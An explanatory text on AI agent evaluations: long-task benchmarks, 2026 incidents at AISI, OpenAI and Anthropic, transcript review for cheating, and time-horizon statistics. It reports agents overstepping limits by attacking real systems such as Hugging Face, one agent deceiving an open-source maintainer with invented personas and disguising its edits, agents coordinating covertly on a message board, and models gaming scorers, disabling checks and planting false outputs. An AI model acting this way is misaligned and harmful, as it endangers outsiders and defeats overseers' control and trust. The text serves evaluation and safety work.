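Epoch AI and METR used existing programs to make very long tasks that a computer can still score. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, an agent has to rebuild an entire program without access to the internet or the original source code. The 25 target programs include command-line utilities, interpreters for programming languages, and software for cryptography and bioinformatics. The agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests. Some of the tests are hidden from the agent, so it can't pass just by storing the expected outputs.

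An evaluator can run the original program on any input and record the correct output, so scoring a project that takes months can be as automatic as scoring one that takes ten minutes. The evaluator also knows that such a program is possible, because the original exists.

Agents need a large budget for projects of this size, because otherwise a failure might only mean the money ran out. Many software benchmarks limit spending to around $1–10, according to Epoch AI, whereas a single run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI uses 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages. Agents get three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) per attempt.

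Leakage is harder to prevent than with HCAST, because the original programs are open source and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them, and it keeps three of the 25 as a private test set. Agents rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild some that showed signs of memorisation. So memorisation probably wasn't the main reason they succeeded, although Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

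MirrorCode makes long tasks easier to score but not easier to time. One target is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and the best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes the same job would take a human engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks, a range too wide to place the task precisely on a time-horizon scale. Rebuilding a program is also unusually well specified, because the original defines what the new version should do. Success is therefore only weak evidence that an agent could design a useful program of its own.

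## Running the agent at full strength without harming outsiders

To find the most an agent can do, an evaluator has to give it good tools, a generous budget and few restrictions. In July 2026, agents running under these conditions at AISI and at OpenAI acted against people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests.

### From first access to a thousand runs

METR's procedure for measuring a time horizon begins with getting the model to work properly. If the developer has not released the model, METR sets up access controls and sorts out any quirks in how the model receives requests and returns replies. If the model is open source, METR needs a hosting company that runs it correctly and reliably, because a faulty copy could lower the score for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

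METR then tries the agent on a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold, which may be general-purpose or a commercial product such as Claude Code or Codex, and to fix spurious failures. For example, an agent might repair the invoice program but report that it is done in a format the scaffold doesn't recognise, so the run continues until time runs out. The agent was able to do the task, and a small change to the scaffold would let it show this.

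The scored runs use a separate, larger test set. If METR adjusted the scaffold on the tasks it later scored, the scaffold might suit those tasks in particular, and the score would exaggerate what the agent could do on others.

METR runs the agent six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in all. The runs are independent, and each ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on tokens or time. Six runs per task are enough for a reasonable average over a large collection of tasks, but they can easily miss a rare success. An agent that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has about a 53% chance of failing all six runs (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

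Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so in theory the thousand runs take about a day. But METR often has to restart them because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Afterwards it checks the runs for cheating and checks whether the agent had enough tokens. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, which is a long time if a developer wants an answer before a release.

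### How the settings change the score

Elaborate scaffolds no longer raise scores as much as they did in AISI's SWE-bench comparison, but a scaffold that loses the agent's work or cuts off its replies can still ruin a result.

A token limit restricts how long the model can reason and how many actions it can take. If most of the failed runs stopped at the limit, the evaluator should raise it and try again. If the agent submitted wrong answers with plenty of tokens left, a larger budget would probably help less. To measure its models' maximum hacking ability in July, OpenAI gave some agents far more room to reason than its commercial products allow.

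Safety filters can affect the score even more. Developers run released models with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or replies. They also train the models to refuse some requests. An evaluator can ask for a version without the classifiers, or for a "helpful-only" version, which also lacks the safety training.

OpenAI ran its agents on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym in July and found that its production filters would have flagged their work as unsafe. With those filters on, an agent might have scored close to zero however skilled the model was. Such a score would be good evidence about the filters but no evidence that the model was harmless. To argue that a model is unable to do harm, evaluators need its score without the filters, because a determined attacker may get round them.

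The same settings affect what an agent does outside its task. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often agents working on ExploitGym attacked systems they had no permission to touch. In preliminary experiments, using the scaffold and standing instructions from its Codex product could cut that rate by more than 99% compared with the lighter instructions OpenAI uses for research models. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to take part in the unauthorised activity. An evaluator who removes a product's scaffold and instructions to find a model's limits may therefore also remove some of what keeps the model from acting outside the test.

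### AISI's agents and the open-source project

On 25 July 2026, AISI began what it considered a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It made 122 runs with agents based on seven models. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were out of scope.

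AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. It also switched off the developers' classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes both choices as common practice in such evaluations. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
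|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The rate of nine runs in 43, about 21%, is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs were also not independent, because that agent left accounts and files in public, with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them.

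In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Extracts from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), suggest that the agent wrongly thought the project was connected with its task. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent harmful files and misleading messages to real people.

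The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to, Scientific American reported.

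AISI discovered the unsanctioned activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. But the activity had started on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation while it ran.

### Why it happened, and what remains uncertain

AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. Open internet access and the missing classifiers gave the agents the opportunity, and nobody had told them what they must not do online. AISI had been unsure whether models with alignment training needed such instructions. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

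The task also contributed. It was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative and transgressive methods. Task design cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even with the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

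Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no classifiers had attacked real targets. Those settings explain how the agents could reach real people, but not why an agent chose to deceive them. The five other models had no recorded unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs of the same evaluation. They may have been better behaved, or just less capable or less persistent.

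AISI urges caution because it observed a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely they would be elsewhere. Its evidence is also mixed on when the agent understood that its actions were real. Clearer instructions might have prevented the deception if the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, but they would be much less effective if it knew the maintainer was a real person.

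XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and AISI had both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model in further tests. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. In August, AISI announced that it intended METR to carry out an independent review, whose scope was still under discussion. As of December, METR does not appear to have published any findings from the review.

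AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its evaluations. The institute could then resume most of its testing, although some of the security work was unfinished.

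### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two weeks before AISI's incident, OpenAI's agents went much further and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym. In each ExploitGym task, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and must retrieve a flag by exploiting only that flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts.

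From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. They had no direct access to the internet and should have been isolated from one another. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way. While looking for alternatives, agents found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service meant for installing software.

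About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Some agents took charge and assigned work to others, and some gave up their own chance of completing a task to gather information for the group. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those involved were running an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and did not intend to release. The rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol.

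The agents' apparent motive was to cheat on the benchmark. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to get past the check they expected, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked.

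METR used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' attempts. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or other attempts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI's report gives more weight to the search for solutions. The difference matters because hiding the answers more carefully would not deter an agent that mainly wants to know how its work will be scored.

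The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Ethical hesitation very rarely changed what they did.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They obtained passwords and other credentials, took limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used exposed credentials belonging to customers of other services. Separately, agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. The company has since shut down the research model and disabled ExploitGym.

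METR's account has limitations. OpenAI set the period and questions that the investigators could cover. There was so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that its analysis was misleading. At least 96 of the transcripts contained false outputs that agents had planted while experimenting with ways to fool the scorer. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but more careful tampering would have been harder to detect.

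### Two weeks of warning

OpenAI had several opportunities to prevent the break-in, as its own chronology shows.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving one another messages on the shared service. An internal team notices some of this activity. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads investigators to ExploitGym. On-call staff advise that the evaluation does not need to stop. |
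| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the service. OpenAI discovers that it has been compromised at administrator level and rebuilds it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to stop ExploitGym. It then finds evidence connecting its agents to the intrusion. |

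OpenAI's monitoring produced a relevant alert two weeks before the break-in, but the people who saw it did not stop the evaluation. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why this mattered.

OpenAI describes the episode as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its scale was unusual, but difficult tasks and persistent models are common in capability testing. METR had already found in its Frontier Risk Report that agents routinely overstepped their limits on hard tasks.

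Other evaluators checked their own records afterwards. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but large evaluation programmes include enough runs for such rare events to happen. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

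### Internet access and isolation

AISI now requires evaluators to justify giving an agent internet access. If an agent needs the internet only to download tools, the evaluator can install them beforehand. If the evaluation is meant to measure what an attacker could do with unrestricted access to online information, isolating the agent may lower its score, and the evaluator should account for this when using the result as an upper bound.

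An evaluator also has to verify that a supposedly isolated system is isolated. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection but reached the internet through a service they were allowed to use. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment run by Irregular, a company that builds cyber evaluations, had left the connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until Anthropic's review in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

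Anthropic concluded that it should have checked every possible route to the internet before starting and monitored the runs as they happened. OpenAI now requires high-risk agents to run inside virtual machines with two independent layers of network isolation, so that if one fails, the other should still hold. OpenAI is also replacing or restricting shared services that could let an agent bypass both layers.

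### Monitoring that can stop a run

AISI's new monitoring can flag or block an out-of-scope action during a run. OpenAI now also monitors agents' reasoning and actions while it trains and evaluates frontier models. It believes the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI reached that conclusion when it already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

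The alert on 27 June shows why the response matters as much as the detection. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. Some false alarms will interrupt legitimate runs and add to the cost of an evaluation, but that is much less serious than letting an attack continue.

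A monitor also needs records that the agent cannot alter. METR found false outputs in the transcripts it received, while OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors use. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors use different records from the ones METR received.

### Explicit scope

The instructions should state which systems the agent may touch and what it may do online. AISI's instructions covered the systems but not internet use. Anthropic did not limit where Claude could look for the flag, and wrongly told it the environment was a simulation with no internet access. When Claude found real systems, it generally assumed they were part of the exercise. In four runs, it attacked a real company because the fictional target had the same name as the company's website. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not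 have gone online if the instructions had clearly explained the scope. Evaluators can also check whether the names they invent already belong to somebody.

Clear instructions mainly prevent misunderstandings. In the Anthropic incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face despite recognising that it was out of scope. An evaluator therefore can't rely on the wording of the task to contain an agent, although a clear rule makes a violation easier to identify and interpret.

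### Solvable tasks

OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This is strong evidence that unsolvable tasks drove much of the behaviour, although some of the 198 may be extremely hard rather than impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. If they are right, models must have obtained some of the correct flags in other ways.

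AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and that agents can solve them in the intended way. The most reliable check is a working solution, which METR has for most of its time-horizon tasks because people completed them while being timed. Working solutions are much harder to get for advanced hacking tasks, since finding out whether a flaw can be exploited may take as much work as exploiting it.

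Removing every task without a known solution would make an evaluation safer, but it would also remove some of the tasks best able to show that an agent has surpassed human experts. An evaluator could instead keep these tasks in a separate set, run them under stricter isolation and let the agent report that it believes a task is impossible. Giving credit for well-supported reports would give an agent facing a broken task an incentive to report it instead of looking for a way out of the test environment.

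## Checking transcripts for cheating and broken tasks

Evaluators often discover that a task is broken only when somebody reads the transcripts after the runs, because it is rarely clear from the scores alone. A score of 1 may come from cheating, as when the invoice agent deletes the failing check. A score of 0 may mean that the agent lacked the skill, or that a missing software package stopped it from running the checks.

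### How a pass or a fail can mislead

The examples below come from two sources. In late 2025 CAISI, as the American testing center was then called, searched its old evaluation records for cheating. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from several organisations.

| Fault | Effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
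| Leaked answer | Too high | GPT-5 found a published walkthrough of a hacking challenge and submitted the flag from it |
| Cheating the scorer | Too high | GPT-4o had to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but flooded it with random data instead |
| Faulty scoring | Too low | A bug in HCAST's scoring made METR underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% |
| Missing tools | Too low | Installing missing Python packages raised performance on a hacking benchmark by 10% |
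| Refusal | Too low | Agents stopped working on hacking tasks without explanation, and the scorer recorded failures |
| Exhausted budget | Too low | Performance on cyberattack tasks kept rising with budgets of up to 50 million tokens |

Successful cheating was fairly rare in CAISI's records. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of the 498 tasks CAISI used from SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, by fitting its code to the tests. In one, it disabled the check that was failing. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models CAISI examined on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded. A failed attempt doesn't inflate a capability score, but it is still evidence of a propensity to cheat.

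### Writing down what counts as cheating

Reviewers need a written definition of cheating, or they will disagree about runs that they all understand. The usual definition is METR's, which covers exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action that the agent takes as a shortcut to its goal. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

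Both definitions depend on the task's rules, which may be unclear. CAISI discovered that it had never told agents not to look up Cybench solutions online. On another benchmark, CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up any more information about a flaw, although it thought downloading the target's source code was reasonable. CAISI now allows the source code, forbids published attacks, and warns agents that causing the required damage in some other way counts as a failure. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms in CAISI's reviews.

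The rules can have a large effect. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges under three sets of instructions, with one run per challenge.

| Instruction about cheating | Passes | Passes with signs of cheating | Clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 78 (37%) | 132 |
| Solve the challenge legitimately; don't look up or read out the flag | 204 | 30 (15%) | 174 |
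| Detailed list of forbidden actions, with automatic failure | 185 | 11 (6%) | 174 |

The middle row covers only 21 models because one run of the experiment was invalid. Earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in 0.3% to 3.4% of the transcripts they examined. The 37% figure does not measure how often agents knowingly broke rules. Agents in that condition had a web search tool and no instruction against using it to find solutions, so many of them broke no stated rule. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted a pass as cheated if the transcript contained any sign of cheating, even if the agent might have solved the challenge without it. The scores still overstated the agents' hacking skill.

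### Reviewing a thousand runs

METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff flag others by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and agree on any changes to the scores.

Keyword searches work well for specific actions, such as opening a file called "solution.sh", but badly when agents can express the same thing in many ways. For example, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues searched transcripts for refusals using the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" (*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, 2026). They found a few, but when they read the transcripts by hand, they found other refusals that contained none of these words.

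A language model judging a transcript can take context into account. On a hacking task, for example, the same command to read a flag file is legitimate as part of an attack on the target server but not on the agent's own machine. But Kouremetis and colleagues noticed that their language-model judge missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. So they added a keyword search that deliberately flagged too much, had the judge recheck any run on which the two methods disagreed, and gave the unresolved cases to a person.

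CAISI also began with "overzealous" reviewer models, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but may never see a run that the models missed. It combined the judgements of several models and gave them examples of what did and did not count. The reviewers became significantly more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution, because flags are hidden in so many ways that an ordinary solution can look like a trick.

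People should also read some unflagged transcripts. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that stopped near a limit, and agents that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. A short success may mean the agent found a shortcut, while a cluster of runs ending at the limit may point to a fault in the tools or the task. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts and found both refusals by the agents and faults in their tools.

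Evaluators can't rely on asking the agent whether it cheated. All five models in AISI's cheating study tried to cheat on its hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. When AISI asked the models about these attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

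### Estimating what reviewers miss

A reviewer's precision is the share of flagged runs that involve cheating, and recall is the share of cheating runs that the reviewer flags. Precision is easy to measure because people can check every flagged run. Recall is harder because the missed cases are among the hundreds of runs that nobody has read.

AISI tested its language-model monitor on cases of cheating that people had already identified, and treats its published rates as lower bounds. Testing on known cases probably makes a monitor look better than it is, because people tend to notice the obvious cases.

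Another method is to read a random sample of the unflagged runs. Suppose a review of 1,000 runs flags 40, all of which involve cheating, and a person then reads 100 of the remaining 960 and finds one more. The best estimate is that about ten of the 960 involve cheating, so recall is about 80% (40 out of 50). But that estimate rests on a single case, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 50. Evaluators therefore need a much larger sample to check for a rare but serious kind of cheating.

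Agreement between reviewers can also be misleading. If two reviewers each flag 5% of runs at random, they will agree on about 90% of them, because both leave most runs unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), language-model judges agreed with two human annotators on 88% of comparisons, where chance would give about 50%. That makes kappa (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76, compared with 0.85 between the two annotators. On the narrower question of whether a response had cheated, the judges agreed with people only 80% of the time, in a sample of just 30 responses.

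Two language models can also make the same mistake. For *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, a Claude model and a GPT model gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs. In a set of cases that the researchers chose for their difficulty and people also labelled, the models' shared verdict matched the human one in only 18 of 23. The models are probably more accurate overall, but the result shows that a second model can't replace a human check.

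### The case for reading logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators cannot trust an agent's score without systematically analysing the agent's logs. They read hundreds of logs from prominent benchmarks and leaderboards, sorted the problems they found, and compared them with published findings from METR, AISI, CAISI and Apollo Research. From this they identified three classes of threat to an evaluation's validity.

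Threats to internal validity make the score a poor measure of the agent's ability. All the faults in the first table can have this effect. Threats to external validity prevent a genuine ability from carrying over to real use. For instance, maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench. The last class, which is specific to safety, covers cases where a score hides harmful behaviour. For example, a coding agent that fails because of a typing error and one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the project both score 0.

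Their most detailed case is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They judged 25 of its 50 tasks to be faulty. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. They then scored 13 models by the share of tasks each model completed in all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

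These averages imply that the models scored under 2% on the faulty tasks, so removing any 25 tasks that agents almost always failed would have had much the same effect. The result therefore depends on whether the tasks really were faulty. There is good evidence that they were, because a team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the same ones. However, Kirgis and colleagues searched only failed runs for faults, so they could not have found tasks that wrongly let agents pass.

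The logs also showed a difference in behavior between two agents with roughly equal benchmark scores. On 13 tasks in which the customer pressed for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and break the airline's policy.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even with better benchmarks, people would still need to check transcripts, because no designer can foresee every shortcut. CAISI's experience with its own rules supports this. They also defend the use of language-model judges against the objection that someone then has to evaluate the judges, arguing that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task. Their own figures only partly support this. On the airline tasks, the two language-model judges found 92% and 96% of the faults that people had found, but about a third of the tasks they flagged were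 sound. Judges this accurate are useful for deciding what people should read, but not for changing scores on their own.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tested the model on its time-horizon tasks under a confidentiality agreement. Using its standard scaffold, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

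METR calculated the time horizon in three ways and got very different results. To see why, suppose an agent makes six attempts at a 20-hour task. It gets full marks by cheating in four, succeeds without cheating in one, and fails without cheating in one.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 1 in 6 (17%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
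| Discard the run | 1 in 2 (50%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 5 in 6 (83%) | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which assumes that the agent would have failed if it had worked honestly. It also makes the result depend on how many cheating runs the reviewers catch. Sol might have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on, in which case 11.3 hours is too low.

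Discarding the runs assumes that the remaining ones show how often the agent would have succeeded without cheating. But if agents cheat mostly when honest work is going badly, the remaining runs will make the agent look too capable. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. With so little data to constrain the fitted curve, the interval extended to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

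Counting cheating as success assumes that finding a hidden answer shows the same ability as doing the work. The resulting figure is also far above 16 hours, the most these tasks can reliably measure.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It noted that the instructions in its scaffold and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the amount of cheating partly depended on the test. As with Claude Mythos 5, METR relied on other evidence instead. The long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, and METR didn't believe that Sol could fully automate AI research.

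The problem had already appeared on a smaller scale with GPT-5.4. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 5.7 hours with cheating counted as failure and about 13 hours with it counted as success. Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly 12 hours, so GPT-5.4 ranked above it only if cheating counted as success. The article is AI-generated and wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work, so the figures need some caution.

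METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It warned that a large drop in visible misbehaviour in future models could be a bad sign, since they might have learned to evade detection. That warning applies to more recent findings. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A lower rate of detected cheating is good news only if reviewers still catch as large a share of the cheating as before.

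### Does cheating show ability?

Kirgis and colleagues consider the view that "a win is a win", meaning that an agent has still shown capability if it succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut. This view has some merit, because extracting hidden source code takes skill, and for some threat models that skill is what matters. For example, an agent trying to sabotage its developer's safety tests would benefit from knowing how to fool a scorer.

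They reply that an evaluation is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may disappear when the setting changes. This seems right for a measure of software work, so an evaluation that counts cheating as success measures the wrong ability. A researcher who asks for a faster training method has no hidden answer for the agent to find, and a company gains nothing from an invoice program that works only on the dates in its tests.

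But cheating doesn't show that the agent couldn't do the task, either. Without an instruction against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 challenges set by Kouremetis and colleagues, but only eight of them cleanly. With the simpler instruction, it passed 20, all cleanly. Counting cheating as failure in the first condition would have scored it at 35%, though it could reach 87% without cheating. GPT-5.4 went from two clean passes to nine, but some other models improved little or not at all.

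When an agent cheats, an evaluator who needs an upper bound on what it can do should close the loophole, state the rule clearly and run the task again, because cheating doesn't prove that the agent can't do the task. If there isn't time before a release, the evaluator can publish the result under each way of counting the cheating, as METR did for Sol.

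## Calculating a time horizon and its error

Once reviewers have decided which runs count as successes, METR has two numbers for each task: how long it takes people and how often the agent completed it. METR fits a curve to these pairs to get the time horizon.

### The success curve

METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks get longer:

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

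Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β is the slope, which controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 0.5, which is why h is the 50% time horizon. Because the logarithms are to base 2, β is the slope per doubling of task length.

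Suppose an agent has a time horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or about 77%.

| Human time | Distance from the horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 doublings shorter | 92% |
| 1 hour | 2 doublings shorter | 77% |
| 4 hours | None | 50% |
| 16 hours | 2 doublings longer | 23% |
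| 64 hours | 4 doublings longer | 8% |

The formula can also be used to find the task length at which the agent has a given chance of success. For an 80% chance, σ(x) must equal 0.8, so x is about 1.39. Dividing by the slope gives 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings, and halving 4 hours 2.3 times gives an 80% time horizon of about 48 minutes. The agent's 99% time horizon is only 71 seconds.

These higher-reliability figures are weaker evidence than the 50% figure. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) pointed out that the top and bottom of a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot be fitted separately, so an agent's 80% horizon may fall when it improves on very hard tasks. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If broken tasks limited every agent to a 98% success rate, every agent's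 99% horizon would be zero.

Kwa and colleagues adapted the method from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. They replaced the estimated difficulty with an independent measurement of the time people need for each task.

### Fitting the curve and drawing the interval

METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's actual results most probable. For each task, it calculates

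S × ln p + (1 − S) × ln(1 − p)

where S is the share of runs that succeeded and p is the chance the curve predicts. It multiplies each result by the task's weight (lower for tasks from larger families), adds them up and looks for the curve with the highest total. It does this separately for each model.

This scoring method penalizes confident mistakes. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs on a very easy task, a curve that predicted 90% scores −0.33, while one that predicted 99.9% scores −0.69. Agents occasionally fail easy tasks, and a few such failures can make the whole curve shallower.

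A model's time horizon can fall even when its results improve. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without failures on short tasks the fitted curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

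A few hard tasks can also distort the fit. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its time horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed every task lasting two to four hours, a range with only six samples.

METR estimates the error with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the same data. It draws task families at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It refits the curve to each resample and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the confidence interval.

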